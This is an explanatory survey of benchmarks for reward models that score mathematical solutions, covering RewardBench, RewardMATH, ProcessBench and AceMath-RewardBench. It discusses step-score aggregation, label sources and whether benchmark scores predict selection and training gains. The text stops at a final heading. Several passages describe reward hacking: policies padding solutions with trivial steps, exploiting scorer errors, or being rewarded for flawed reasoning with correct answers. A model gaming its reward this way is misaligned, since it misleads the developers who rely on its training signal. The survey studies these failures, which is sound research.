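# Benchmarks for Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning: What They Measure and What They Predict

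## How reward models for mathematical reasoning work and where they are used

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a problem and a proposed solution and returns a score for the solution. In mathematical reasoning, a language model, called the policy, writes the solutions, usually as a series of short steps ending in a final answer. Developers use the scores to choose among several solutions, to steer the policy while it writes, and to train it. These uses all depend on accurate scores, so research groups have built benchmarks that test reward models on solutions whose correctness people or programs have already established.

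*A Survey on Feedback-based Multi-step Reasoning for Large Language Models on Mathematics* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2025) traces the method to 2021, when Cobbe and colleagues trained a model to predict whether a whole solution was correct. A year later, Uesato and colleagues added labels for individual steps and found little difference on grade-school problems. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI collected about 800,000 human labels of single steps and released them as the dataset PRM800K. They found that a step-level model clearly beat a whole-solution one on the harder problems of the MATH dataset. In *Math-Shepherd* (2023), Wang, Li and colleagues replaced the human labellers with an automatic procedure, which many later reward models adopted.

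### What each kind of scorer outputs

Lightman and colleagues illustrate their labelling with a short algebra problem. A fraction equals 2/5, and its denominator is 7 less than three times its numerator; the task is to find the numerator. The answer is 14. Suppose a policy writes this solution:

1. Call the numerator x, so the denominator is 3x − 7.
2. Then x/(3x − 7) = 2/5, which gives 5x = 2(3x − 7).
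3. Multiplying out, 5x = 6x − 7.
4. So x = 7.

Step 3 is wrong, because 2 times 7 is 14. (The scores below are invented for illustration.)

An outcome reward model (ORM) returns one number for the complete solution, say 0.12, which estimates the probability that the solution is correct. Its training labels usually come from checking only the final answer. A process reward model (PRM) returns one number per step, say 0.98, 0.96, 0.07 and 0.05, where the drop at the third number indicates an error in step 3. A critic model is a general language model prompted to judge the solution in words. It has no trained scoring head, and it writes a short review that ends in a verdict such as "the first error is in step 3". Some recent PRMs also generate text before they score. The model in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) generates a chain of reasoning, then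 a label for each step, then a label for the outcome, so it differs from a critic only in its specialized training.

An answer verifier ignores the steps. It extracts the final answer, 7, compares it with the reference answer, 14, and returns 0. The verifier may be a program or a model, and it sometimes fails to recognise that "14", "x = 14" and "28/2" are the same answer. It also needs a reference answer, whereas an ORM, a PRM or a critic can score a solution to an unsolved problem.

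If the last line is changed to "So x = 14" and step 3 is left as it was, the verifier returns 1 because the answer is correct, even though the derivation contains a false equation and a conclusion that does not follow from it. A good PRM should still give step 3 a low score. An ORM may well score the solution highly, since final-answer checking would have labelled such solutions as correct in its training data. *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Amjad, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the opposite mismatch, a solution to a word problem about planting flowers in which the steps arrive at 5 but the last line states the answer as 6. A verifier rejects it, while a PRM would have no error to mark down before that line.

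### From step scores to one solution score

To choose between whole solutions, a PRM's user must reduce each solution's step scores to a single number. The product of the scores is the natural choice if each score is the probability that the step is correct given the earlier ones, because the product is then the probability that every step is correct. The minimum treats a solution as only as good as its weakest step. A third rule uses only the last step's score. Some users prefer the geometric mean, which is the T-th root of the product for a solution of T steps and so removes the product's penalty on longer solutions.

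These rules can rank the same solutions differently. Suppose solution A solves the fraction problem in four steps that score 0.90 each, and solution B does it in two steps that score 0.80 and 0.95.

| Rule | Solution A | Solution B | Rule selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.66 | 0.76 | B |
| Minimum | 0.90 | 0.80 | A |
| Last step | 0.90 | 0.95 | B |
| Geometric mean | 0.90 | 0.87 | A |

The choice of rule for combining step scores can change which solution is selected while barely affecting how often the final answer is correct. Lightman and colleagues tried the product and the minimum, each with two treatments of ambiguous steps, and accuracy stayed between 77.4% and 78.2%. They settled on the product, though later papers often cite them for the minimum. In *StrictPRMBench*, Zheng (2026) held the candidate solutions and step scores fixed and varied only the rule. With a PRM from Alibaba's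 Qwen team and 32 candidates per problem, the product and the geometric mean selected different solutions on 216 of 500 MATH problems, but the selected answers were correct on 372 and 369 problems, respectively. In a case like this, the rule matters little to someone who wants only the final answer, but it does matter to someone who wants to read or reuse the reasoning.

Zheng also deleted one step from a candidate solution, had the PRM score the shortened version, and returned it to the candidate set. Across seven scoring models and two datasets, this changed which solution was selected more often when solutions were ranked by the product of their step scores than by the geometric mean, by 9.6 percentage points on average. A shorter solution has fewer scores to multiply, so ranking by the product can favour a solution because it omits a step. The difference was small for the Qwen PRM, at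 under one point on grade-school problems.

Some developers choose a rule for combining step scores on principle. In *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025), the arithmetic mean did slightly better than the minimum, but the developers chose the minimum because one error invalidates a proof. *PRISM* (2026) adds a separate check of the final answer. A solution that fails the check scores at most 0.3 and one that passes scores at least 0.5, so the share of good steps affects the ranking only within each group.

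### Step labels, step correctness and step value

The appropriate rule depends on what the step scores mean, which depends on the labels in the training data. These labels commonly come from three sources.

People can label each step by hand. Lightman and colleagues had labellers mark steps in PRM800K as positive, negative or neutral and, for most of the dataset, stop at the first negative one. This is slow and costly, and the labels are imbalanced. Only 14.2% of the solutions end correctly, but 73.1% of the labelled steps are correct, since a failed solution usually starts with correct steps. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) argues that PRMs inherit this imbalance and give too much credit to steps that merely look plausible.

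Monte Carlo labeling doesn't require anyone to read the steps. Wang and colleagues take a solution up to a given step, have a language model complete it several times (eight in their experiments), and count how many completions reach the reference answer. The soft label is the fraction that succeed. The hard label is 1 if any completion succeeds and 0 if none does. In the fraction problem, six of eight completions after the faulty step 3 might repeat the error, while two go back to the equation in step 2 and reach the reference answer, 14. Step 3 would then have a soft label of 0.25 and a hard label of 1, so the hard label would mark a false equation as a good step.

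The remaining option is to prompt a strong language model to judge each step. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) of the Qwen team compared all three sources of labels by training PRMs on them and testing the PRMs on ProcessBench, a benchmark for finding the first wrong step. The PRM trained on human labels scored 56.5 out of 100, the one trained on a language model's judgements 46.5, and the one trained on Monte Carlo labels 40.1. The human labels covered a different and smaller set of solutions, so the cleanest comparison is between the other two PRMs, which were trained on the same solutions with different labels. Zhang and colleagues then kept only the solutions on which the Monte Carlo labels and the judge agreed about where the error was. About 40% of the solutions remained, and a PRM trained on them did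 roughly as well as one trained on the judge's labels for the full set.

These numbers can represent two different quantities, step correctness and step value. Step correctness is whether a step is mathematically valid given what precedes it. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) calls a step erroneous if its conclusion is false or does not follow from the context. It adds that the correctness of later steps is no longer well defined after the first error, which is why many datasets record only where the first error occurs. Step value is the probability that a given policy reaches the correct final answer from that point, and *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) defines its process rewards this way. Monte Carlo labels estimate step value, while human labellers and language-model judges try to judge correctness.

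A step's value does not always match its correctness. A valid first step on a very hard problem has a low value if the policy nearly always fails later, and an invalid step has a high value if the policy tends to notice the error and recover. Unlike correctness, value also changes with the policy. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) note in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* that the literature uses the name "process reward model" (PRM) for models that estimate either quantity. Anyone choosing a PRM therefore has to find out which one it estimates.

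*Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) assumes that any incorrect step leads to an incorrect final answer. Under this assumption, a step is correct exactly when at least one correct solution contains it, so a hard Monte Carlo label with enough completions would identify correct steps. Flawed solutions with correct answers violate the assumption, and the evidence on how common they are is mixed. When Zhang and colleagues had people check correct-answer solutions from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, a substantial share contained errors. The share grew with problem difficulty, so the assumption looks safest on easy problems. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports that such solutions are extremely rare on MATH problems. However, that study used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model, to grade solutions, which may miss errors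 that people catch, and it did not include the olympiad-level sets where Zhang and colleagues found flawed solutions most often.

The distinction also resolves much of the disagreement about how to aggregate step scores. Suppose a PRM estimates value and scores each step of a four-step solution at 0.5. The estimated chance of a correct answer is 0.5, but the product of the scores is 0.06 because it counts the same uncertainty four times. The last score already reflects the whole solution. Consistent with this, Zhang and colleagues found that the last step's score works best for PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels, while the product or the minimum works best for those trained on human or model judgements. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) reports the same split between human-labelled PRMs and those of the Math-Shepherd type. Comparing two PRMs under the same aggregation rule can therefore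 put one at a disadvantage.

### Selection, search and training

Best-of-N is the simplest use of a reward model. The policy writes N solutions, the reward model scores them, and the user keeps the highest-scoring one. The usual baseline is majority voting, which takes the most common final answer and needs no reward model. Zhang and colleagues sampled eight solutions per problem on seven test sets. On average, the majority answer was correct for 66.2% of problems, and at least one of the eight was correct for 74.7%, so a perfect selector could gain 8.5 points over voting. Their best PRM, with 72 billion parameters, reached 69.3%, about a third of that possible gain.

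Guided search uses the PRM's scores while solutions are still being generated. The policy proposes several next steps, the PRM scores each resulting partial solution, and the search continues from the best few and drops the others. Value is arguably the better guide here, since the goal is to find partial solutions that will lead to a correct answer. Scoring errors also do more harm than in best-of-N, because a wrongly discarded branch never reaches a final answer.

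Reinforcement learning uses the scores to change the policy. The policy writes solutions, each solution receives a reward, and an update makes highly rewarded outputs more likely. Wang and colleagues gave a reward after every step and raised a 7-billion-parameter model from 77.9% to 84.1% on grade-school problems. A single reward from an ORM at the end of each solution raised it to 81.8%. Many developers have since replaced the learned scorer with a verifiable reward, computed by an answer verifier or a formal rule. DeepSeek-R1 is the best-known example. Such a reward is easy to compute wherever reference answers exist, but it does not identify which step caused a failure, and it gives the full reward to a flawed solution with a correct answer.

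Verifiable rewards are attractive largely because they limit reward hacking, in which a policy raises its reward by exploiting errors in the scorer instead of solving the task. A process reward is easy to hack when it is a sum over steps, as in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), because a policy can increase a sum of positive scores by adding trivial but correct steps. Wei and colleagues describe one remedy, which caps the reward and subtracts the scores of neighbouring steps so that repetition does not raise the total. Gadetsky and colleagues saw rapid hacking when they trained policies against a PRM built on human labels. With their own PRM, which they trained without labels, hacking was rarer and milder but did not disappear. One small policy nonetheless finished 4% more accurate with this PRM than with a verifiable outcome reward, so learned rewards can still be useful.

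Overoptimization occurs when further optimization against an imperfect reward lowers true performance. It can happen without training, as in best-of-N selection. On the easiest fifth of the MATH problems, Lightman and colleagues found that their ORM's best-of-N accuracy fell slightly as N grew. A larger N makes it more likely that at least one solution is wrong in a way the ORM scores highly. Their PRM showed no such decline. Optimization pressure is greater in reinforcement learning because the policy keeps changing in whatever direction the scorer rewards, and it may end up writing solutions unlike any in the scorer's training data or in a benchmark.

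Testing reward models on a benchmark takes much less compute than comparing them by reinforcement learning, which requires a separate training run for each, with fresh solutions to generate and score throughout. A standard PRM scores all the steps of a solution in a single pass, and the benchmark's solutions and labels are fixed, so a developer can compare a dozen reward models without training a policy. But the comparison is useful only if benchmark scores have predictive validity, meaning that they forecast the gain a reward model brings once it is in use. An early result raises some doubt about this. Zhang and colleagues trained three PRMs, on human labels, model judgements and Monte Carlo labels, which scored 64.9%, 65.3% and 65.9% respectively in best-of-8 selection, the reverse of their benchmark ranking. The spread is a single point and all three fell short of majority voting, so the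 reversal may be partly noise, but a 16-point gap on the benchmark gave the higher scorer no advantage in selection. To choose a reward model by its benchmark score, developers need to know whether this result is an exception and whether such scores can forecast the outcome of a training run.

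## Testing whether a reward model picks the correct solution

The most direct benchmark for a reward model gives it a correct and an incorrect solution to the same problem and records which one it scores higher. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) contains such pairs for chat, safety, code and mathematics, and reports results for more than 80 reward models. Each of the 447 mathematics pairs consists of a correct reference solution written by a person and a language model's incorrect solution from PRM800K. A reward model's accuracy is the percentage of pairs in which it scores the correct solution higher, so guessing gives 50%.

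Strong models came close to the maximum score. Lambert and colleagues published a single reasoning score that gives equal weight to the mathematics pairs and to pairs of working and buggy programs. The best open model in their ranking, ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, scored 97.3%. Even if it scored 100% on the programs, it must have scored at least 94.6% on the mathematics to reach that average.

Some of this success may have little to do with mathematics. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning*, point out that people skip steps that language models write out. For the fraction problem in the previous section, a person might write only "5x = 6x − 14, so x = 14", while a model would give four numbered lines. The same group later found, in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (2025), that the human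 solutions averaged 219 tokens (words or parts of words) and the machine-written ones 407. A reward model that simply gave shorter text higher scores would therefore do well on these pairs.

Oasst-rm-2.1-pythia-1.4b, a small ORM, was among the top-ranked models on RewardBench. Its accuracy dropped sharply when GPT-4o rewrote the human solutions as full step-by-step derivations and the incorrect solutions were left unchanged. The rewritten solutions were still mathematically correct, so the drop suggests that the model had relied on length or style to identify the correct solutions.

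### One correct solution against nine incorrect ones

Kim and colleagues built RewardMATH to remove this cue and to replace the single comparison with several. Each of its 483 problems has one correct and nine incorrect solutions. A language model wrote the correct solutions with full steps, and a range of models wrote the incorrect ones, so no single model's style marks a solution as wrong.

The main metric is accuracy, the share of problems for which the correct solution scores higher than all nine incorrect ones. Accuracy treats second place the same as last place, so Kim and colleagues also report the mean reciprocal rank (MRR), which is the average over all problems of 1 divided by the correct solution's rank.

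Suppose a reward model gives the correct solution 0.91 and the incorrect ones 0.94, 0.85, 0.77, 0.60, 0.52, 0.41, 0.33, 0.20 and 0.08. The correct solution ranks second, so the problem counts as a failure under strict accuracy and contributes 1/2 to the MRR, although the reward model got eight of the nine pairwise comparisons right. The table shows how the metrics can disagree for two invented reward models on three problems, with random scoring for comparison.

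| Reward model | Ranks of the correct solution | Strict accuracy | MRR | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1, 2, 5 | 33% | 0.57 | 81% |
| Model B | 1, 1, 10 | 67% | 0.70 | 67% |
| Random scores | any | 10% | 0.29 | 50% |

Model A gets more of the individual comparisons right, but model B more often gives the correct solution the highest score. B is therefore better when only the highest-scoring solution is kept. A may be better for reinforcement learning, where the scores of all sampled solutions can affect the update.

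### Why scores fall with nine comparisons

Scores would fall even if the incorrect solutions were no harder to reject. If a reward model wins each comparison with probability 0.95 and the nine comparisons are independent, it wins all of them with probability 0.95⁹, or about 63%.

The comparisons are not independent, however, because all nine involve the same correct solution. A reward model that scores this solution too low will tend to get several comparisons wrong at once. A random scorer gets each comparison right half the time, so if the comparisons were independent, its strict accuracy would be 0.5⁹, or 0.2%. Its actual strict accuracy is 10%, because each of the ten solutions is equally likely to get the highest score.

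Problems also differ in difficulty. Let p be the probability that the reward model scores the correct solution to a given problem above a randomly drawn incorrect one. If the nine incorrect solutions are independent draws, the correct solution outscores all nine with probability p⁹, and strict accuracy is the average of p⁹ over problems. This is at least as large as the ninth power of pairwise accuracy, which is the average of p. For example, if p is 1 on half the problems and 0.9 on the other half, pairwise accuracy is still 95%, but strict accuracy is 69%. It would be 63% if p were 0.95 on every problem.

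Pairwise accuracy limits strict accuracy even without these assumptions. With nine comparisons per problem, a reward model with 95% pairwise accuracy loses 45 of the 900 comparisons in 100 problems. Its strict accuracy is lowest, at 55%, if each loss falls on a different problem, and highest, at 95%, if all the losses fall on five problems. So if a model scores 95% on the old pairs and below 55% on RewardMATH, the larger number of comparisons cannot fully explain the drop. The model must also be losing a larger share of individual comparisons, as one would expect if it had relied on length to judge the old pairs.

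### How reward models and critics scored

The rankings changed as well as the scores. In *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning*, Oasst-rm-2.1-pythia-1.4b fell below Beaver-7b-v2.0-reward, which had ranked last of the tested models on RewardBench. Internlm2-7b-reward, another ORM, came first. The change in the solutions probably accounts for much of the reordering, because a stricter metric alone would lower every model's score but would not usually move a model from near the top to below the former last place.

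Critic models did worst on RewardMATH. Most scored close to zero, below the 10% that random scoring would give, which seems odd for models with any mathematical ability. Only the GPT-4 family did better. On RewardBench, both GPT-4 and Prometheus-2-7B, a smaller model specialized in evaluation, had looked like usable reward models.

Ties explain the near-zero scores. Kim and colleagues had critics rate each solution separately, and most critics gave correct and incorrect solutions the same rating. Strict accuracy requires the correct solution to score higher than every other, so a tie counts as a failure. A critic that rates all ten solutions 5 out of 5 gets 0%, but would get 10% if ties were broken at random. The near-zero scores therefore don't mean that critics preferred wrong solutions. Ties are still a practical problem, because they leave best-of-N selection without a winner and give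 reinforcement learning no basis for favouring one solution over another.

These critics date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to current models. Even a stronger critic can give two solutions the same rating if the scale is coarse, so anyone testing a critic should report the shares of ties and wrong preferences separately.

### How Kim and colleagues validated the design

In a 2024 paper, Kim and colleagues argue that a benchmark is reliable if its scores track the results of optimizing a policy against the reward model. They compared benchmark scores with changes in the policy's accuracy on mathematics test sets, and they report a strong positive correlation for RewardMATH and a weak one for RewardBench.

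They also looked for overoptimization in a controlled experiment, using a stronger "gold" reward model in place of human judgement and training other reward models on different amounts of data. They then optimized policies against these models through best-of-N and through proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting policy. They plotted the results against Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far optimization has moved the policy's outputs from where they started. Reward models trained on less data reached their peak gold reward at a lower KL divergence, so overoptimization set in earlier. The accuracy of final answers also declined.

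The RewardMATH paper ran best-of-N with existing reward models on solutions from MetaMATH-Mistral-7B, a policy specialized in mathematics. Selecting with Oasst-rm-2.1-pythia-1.4b quickly led to overoptimization, despite that model's high RewardBench score. Performance declined less with reward models that scored higher on RewardMATH.

The 2025 paper tests the design more systematically, with 14 reward models (nine ORMs and five PRMs). It adds a general-purpose policy, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to the mathematical one. For the PRMs, it combines step scores using the geometric mean.

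To measure overoptimization, they had each policy write 1,024 solutions to every problem in MATH500, a set of 500 problems from the MATH dataset. Each reward model then selected a solution from samples of increasing size. For best-of-N, they calculate the KL divergence as log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 5.93 for N = 1,024. They let x be the square root of the KL divergence and fit the rewards with a curve of the form x(α − βx), which rises and then can fall. If f is the fitted curve for the gold reward model and g the one for the reward model under test, the degree of overoptimization is

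γ = ∫₀ᵏ |f(x) − g(x)| dx ÷ ∫₀ᵏ f(x) dx,

where k is the end of the measured range. A γ of 0 means the two curves coincide. Measuring it takes more than 500,000 scored solutions per reward model, about a hundred times as many as RewardMATH's 4,830, which is why a benchmark that estimates γ would be useful.

The group used a PRM from Skywork as its gold model because that PRM did best when selecting from 64 solutions. But it makes errors too, and a reward model that shares them will look better than it is. The group therefore also calculated γ with final-answer accuracy as the true reward, and the table uses this version. For seven of the 16 designs the group compared, the table gives r², the share of the variation in γ that a linear fit to the benchmark score explains.

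| Correct solutions | Incorrect solutions | Comparison | r², MetaMATH-Mistral-7B | r², Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | GPT-4 without preference training | 1 to 1 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Human | One from a random model | 1 to 1 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o rewrite | GPT-4 without preference training | 1 to 1 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| GPT-4o rewrite | One from a random model | 1 to 1 | 0.82 | 0.60 |
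| GPT-4o rewrite | Three style variants from GPT-4o | 1 to 3 | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| GPT-4o rewrite | Nine from random models | 1 to 9 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| Three from random models | Three from random models | 3 to 3 | 0.94 | 0.84 |

The top row is the RewardBench design, and the one-to-nine row has the same form as RewardMATH. Most of the improvement in r² between them comes from changing the solutions rather than adding comparisons. With one comparison per problem, changing only the correct solutions or only the incorrect ones raises r² to at most 0.25, while changing both raises it to 0.82 for one policy and 0.60 for the other. Going from one incorrect solution to nine then adds 0.12 and 0.20, respectively.

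Extra comparisons help little if the solutions are too alike. Three style variants of a GPT-4o answer gave a much lower r² than one incorrect solution from a random model. *RM-Bench* (2024) also uses style variants, with correct and incorrect answers from the same model. A later section covers how well its scores predict best-of-N gains. For a private test, the table suggests collecting solutions from many models before adding more comparisons per problem.

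### How far the validation reaches

These correlations are based on only 14 reward models. With that few, an r² of 0.80 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.49 to 0.94, even treating the models as independent draws. The difference between the RewardBench design and the better designs is large enough to take seriously, but differences of a few hundredths among the better designs mean little.

The evidence is also partly circular. The group found that γ correlates strongly with accuracy when a reward model selects from 64 solutions to the MATH500 problems. But γ is calculated from such selections, on the same problems and with the same policies, so a high correlation is close to guaranteed. The benchmark designs also use MATH500 problems. Better evidence comes from 390 problems from the Chinese college entrance exam, where γ also had a strong relationship with best-of-64 accuracy.

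PPO is a more demanding test because it changes the policy. The group trained MetaMATH-Mistral-7B against ten of the reward models and Llama-3-8B-Instruct against nine. The Llama runs included no PRMs because Llama's outputs were hard to split into steps. The correlation between γ and accuracy after PPO was still strong, with r² above 0.7.

Strict accuracy tracked γ and best-of-N results more closely than average pairwise accuracy did, but pairwise accuracy tracked PPO results more closely. One design with an r² near 0.9 against γ reached only 0.74 against PPO performance, while another reached more than 0.83 against PPO performance. Kim and colleagues see this as an example of Goodhart's law, by which a measure loses its value once it becomes a target, and they advise against designing a benchmark solely to match γ. With nine or ten training runs per policy, the difference between 0.74 and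 0.83 could easily be chance. Their explanation is still plausible, because best-of-N depends on which solution ranks first and PPO depends on a stable signal across many solutions.

A separate study, *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024), found only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the performance of the resulting policy. Policies trained with similarly accurate reward models could still perform differently. It also found that how accuracy is measured affects how well it predicts policy performance, which fits the large differences between Kim and colleagues' designs. *RewardBench 2* (2025) adds that such correlations depend on the downstream tasks chosen, so a correlation measured on high-school mathematics with policies of 7 or 8 billion parameters may not hold for harder problems or stronger policies. It also classes RewardMATH among the benchmarks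 without unseen prompts, so a reward model may have encountered the problems during training.

### AceMath's benchmark and later uses of RewardMATH

*AceMath* (Liu, Chen and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2024) introduced AceMath-RewardBench, which measures best-of-N selection directly instead of fixing the number of correct solutions. It covers seven datasets, from grade-school to olympiad problems, with 64 candidate solutions per problem from eight language models. The metric, rm@8, is best-of-8 accuracy averaged over 100 random draws of candidates.

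This is closer to actual use than a comparison with exactly one correct solution in ten. Varied candidates also make it harder for a reward model to succeed by recognizing one model's style. However, rm@8 depends on the candidates as well as the reward model, whose choice cannot affect the result when all eight solutions are right or all eight are wrong. A useful comparison therefore needs the accuracy of a random choice from the pool and the share of draws that contain at least one correct solution.

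In Liu and colleagues' tests on their own policies, the gain from a reward model depended on which policy generated the solutions. Averaged over seven test sets, selecting from eight solutions with AceMath-72B-RM, their largest reward model, raised the accuracy of their 1.5-billion-parameter policy by 9.4 points, from 60.0% to 69.4%. The gain was 5.8 points for the 7-billion-parameter policy (from 67.2% to 73.0%) and 3.0 points for the 72-billion-parameter policy (from 71.8% to 74.8%). Liu and colleagues also report that AceMath-72B-RM consistently outperforms earlier reward models, including Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B. However, they designed both the benchmark and the reward model to resist style bias, so results on other developers' benchmarks are stronger evidence for a buyer.

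Later papers have used RewardMATH in ways that make scores hard to compare. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), which tested critics that can use outside tools to check solutions, kept only one of the nine incorrect solutions for each of the 483 problems, chosen at random. Guessing gives 50% in this version and 10% under strict accuracy, so a RewardMATH score is hard to interpret without knowing which version produced it. The critics with tools beat the baseline critics by a wider margin than on RewardBench's mathematics subset, although their results come from a single run and the baseline results are averages of five.

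*Confidence as a Reward* (2025) used RewardMATH to test whether models that solve problems well also judge solutions well. Across eight models from the Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 families, accuracy on the MATH test set and RewardMATH score had a correlation of 0.83. The paper concludes that a strong reasoning model can serve as a strong reward model without further training. With only eight models, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from roughly 0.30 to 0.97. Larger models within a family also tend to be better at most tasks, so the correlation doesn't show that mathematical ability is what makes a model a better judge.

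A model that can solve the problem could raise its score by favouring the candidate whose final answer matches its own, without checking any steps. This works whenever the nine incorrect solutions end in wrong answers. A model could therefore score highly on RewardMATH even if it cannot find the error in a derivation, so someone who needs step-by-step feedback has to test for that ability separately.

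## Testing whether a model finds the first wrong step

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used test of whether a model can find the first error in a solution. It contains 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems, and experts marked the first wrong step, if any, in each. The model receives a problem and a solution divided into steps, and must return the number of the first wrong step, or −1 if every step is correct. It earns credit for a flawed solution only by identifying that step, so comparing final answers, which can be enough to pass RewardMATH, is not enough here.

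### How Zheng and colleagues built the test

The problems come from the test sets of four public datasets. GSM8K contains grade-school word problems, MATH contains competition problems, and OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH go up to olympiad level. Twelve open models, eight from Alibaba's Qwen family and four from Meta's Llama family, generated the solutions, 400 for GSM8K and 1,000 for each of the other three datasets. For each dataset, half of the solutions end in the correct answer and half in a wrong one.

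Some models start a new paragraph after every line of a solution, while others put several deductions in one paragraph, which changes what "the first wrong step" refers to. Zheng and colleagues therefore removed all line breaks and had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct insert new ones so that each step would be one complete piece of reasoning. Qwen altered the content of fewer than 0.5% of solutions, and the team dropped any solution whose final answer changed.

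Annotators with doctoral-level training in mathematics then looked for the earliest error in each solution. They could consult the dataset's reference solution, which the models under test do not see. Errors included wrong calculations, invalid deductions, misapplied concepts, and missing conditions or justifications. Three annotators read each solution, and if they disagreed, a fourth and then a fifth joined until three had given the same answer. The team discarded a solution if no three of the five agreed. It also discarded the under 1% of solutions that had a wrong final answer but in which the annotators found no error. In all, it discarded about 30% of the solutions.

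One of the remaining solutions, written by Qwen2-7B-Instruct, tries to find the integer n from 0 to 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. ProcessBench numbers the steps from 0. In shortened form, the first four are:

0. Cosine repeats every 360°.
1. 568° − 360° = 208°, so cos 568° = cos 208°.
2. Cosine is symmetric about 180°, so cos θ = cos(180° − θ), and therefore cos 208° = cos(−28°).
3. Cosine is an even function, so cos(−28°) = cos 28°.

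The label is 2, because cos(180° − θ) equals −cos θ, not cos θ. Symmetry about 180° gives cos θ = cos(360° − θ), which turns 208° into the correct answer, 152°. Step 3 is harder to judge because its equation is true but continues a derivation that has already failed, so two careful annotators could label it differently. For this reason, ProcessBench labels only the first error. A model that answers 3 or −1 gets no credit.

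### How the F1 score works

For each of the four subsets, Zheng and colleagues calculate a model's accuracy on the flawed solutions, a, and its accuracy on the correct ones, b. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2ab ÷ (a + b).

(Elsewhere in machine learning, F1 usually combines precision and recall.)

Suppose a model names the first error in 7.4% of the flawed solutions and accepts 93.8% of the correct ones. The plain mean is 50.6, but the F1 score, which is the harmonic mean, is 2 × 7.4 × 93.8 ÷ 101.2, or 13.7. F1 is more informative because a program that accepted every solution by returning −1 would have a plain mean of 50 but an F1 of 0. F1 depends mostly on the weaker accuracy. Here, one more point on flawed solutions raises it by about 1.7, while one more point on correct solutions raises it by about 0.01.

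Two critics can still have similar F1 scores when one misses nearly every error and the other raises false alarms on most correct solutions. On OlympiadBench, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, prompted as a critic, found the first error in 7.7% of flawed solutions and accepted 91.7% of correct ones, for an F1 of 14.2. Qwen2-7B-Instruct had an F1 of 14.7, but found the first error in 22.4% of flawed solutions and accepted only 10.9% of correct ones. Anyone choosing a model should therefore look at both accuracies. False alarms, for example, do particular harm in guided search.

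ProcessBench's main score is the unweighted average of its four F1 scores, so the 400 GSM8K solutions count as much as the 1,000 from Omni-MATH.

### Turning step scores into an answer

A critic model outputs a step number, but a PRM returns a score for each step, so its user has to set a threshold and take the first step that scores below it. If a PRM gives four steps the scores 0.98, 0.81, 0.62 and 0.35, a threshold of 0.9 selects the second step, 0.7 selects the third, and 0.5 selects the fourth.

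Most of the PRMs that Zheng and colleagues tested label each step as correct or incorrect, so they needed no threshold. Two PRMs from Skywork return only a score, so the team chose the threshold with the highest F1 on the GSM8K subset and used it for all four subsets. This makes the GSM8K result slightly optimistic, and the threshold may not suit harder problems. The team also reported results with the best threshold for each subset. With those thresholds, the larger Skywork PRM, which has 7 billion parameters, rose from 22.9 to 27.1 on OlympiadBench, but its average rose by less than two points, from 42.1 to about 44, so a poor threshold explains little of its weakness on hard problems.

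A model that estimates step value needs a different rule, because its score may be low for a valid step on a hard problem. In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, Nikulkov (2026) trained a reward model to predict, after each token, the score that the finished solution will receive. To find errors, Nikulkov looked for a step where the score drops sharply. Nikulkov considered three measures of the drop and chose both the measure and the threshold on the GSM8K subset. Because these choices leave some room to fit the method to that subset, the results on the other three subsets are better evidence.

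### Flawed solutions with correct answers

Because the annotators read every solution regardless of its final answer, ProcessBench also shows how often a correct answer follows from flawed work.

| Subset | Solutions with a correct answer | Of these, containing an error | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 200 | 7 | 3.5% |
| MATH | 500 | 94 | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 500 | 161 | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | 500 | 259 | 51.8% |

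Among solutions with correct final answers, the share containing an error rises with problem difficulty for every model that wrote solutions, and no model is much worse than the rest. Zheng and colleagues see this as a limitation of reinforcement learning that rewards only final answers. On problems like those in Omni-MATH, about half of the rewarded solutions would contain an error.

These percentages describe solutions by 2024 models, sampled to keep the weakest and strongest models from dominating, and exclude solutions on which annotators could not agree, so they do not directly give the rate for any particular policy. The definition of an error is also strict, so a solution that omits a necessary justification counts as flawed even if every statement in it is true. Differences in policies and grading standards may explain why the study graded by Gemini 2.5 Pro, mentioned in the first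 section, found so few flawed solutions.

In Omni-MATH, 34% of the flawed solutions still reach the correct answer. A model that treats a correct final answer as proof of correct reasoning will miss the errors in all of them, so these solutions also make the benchmark harder to pass by that shortcut.

### The first results, in 2024

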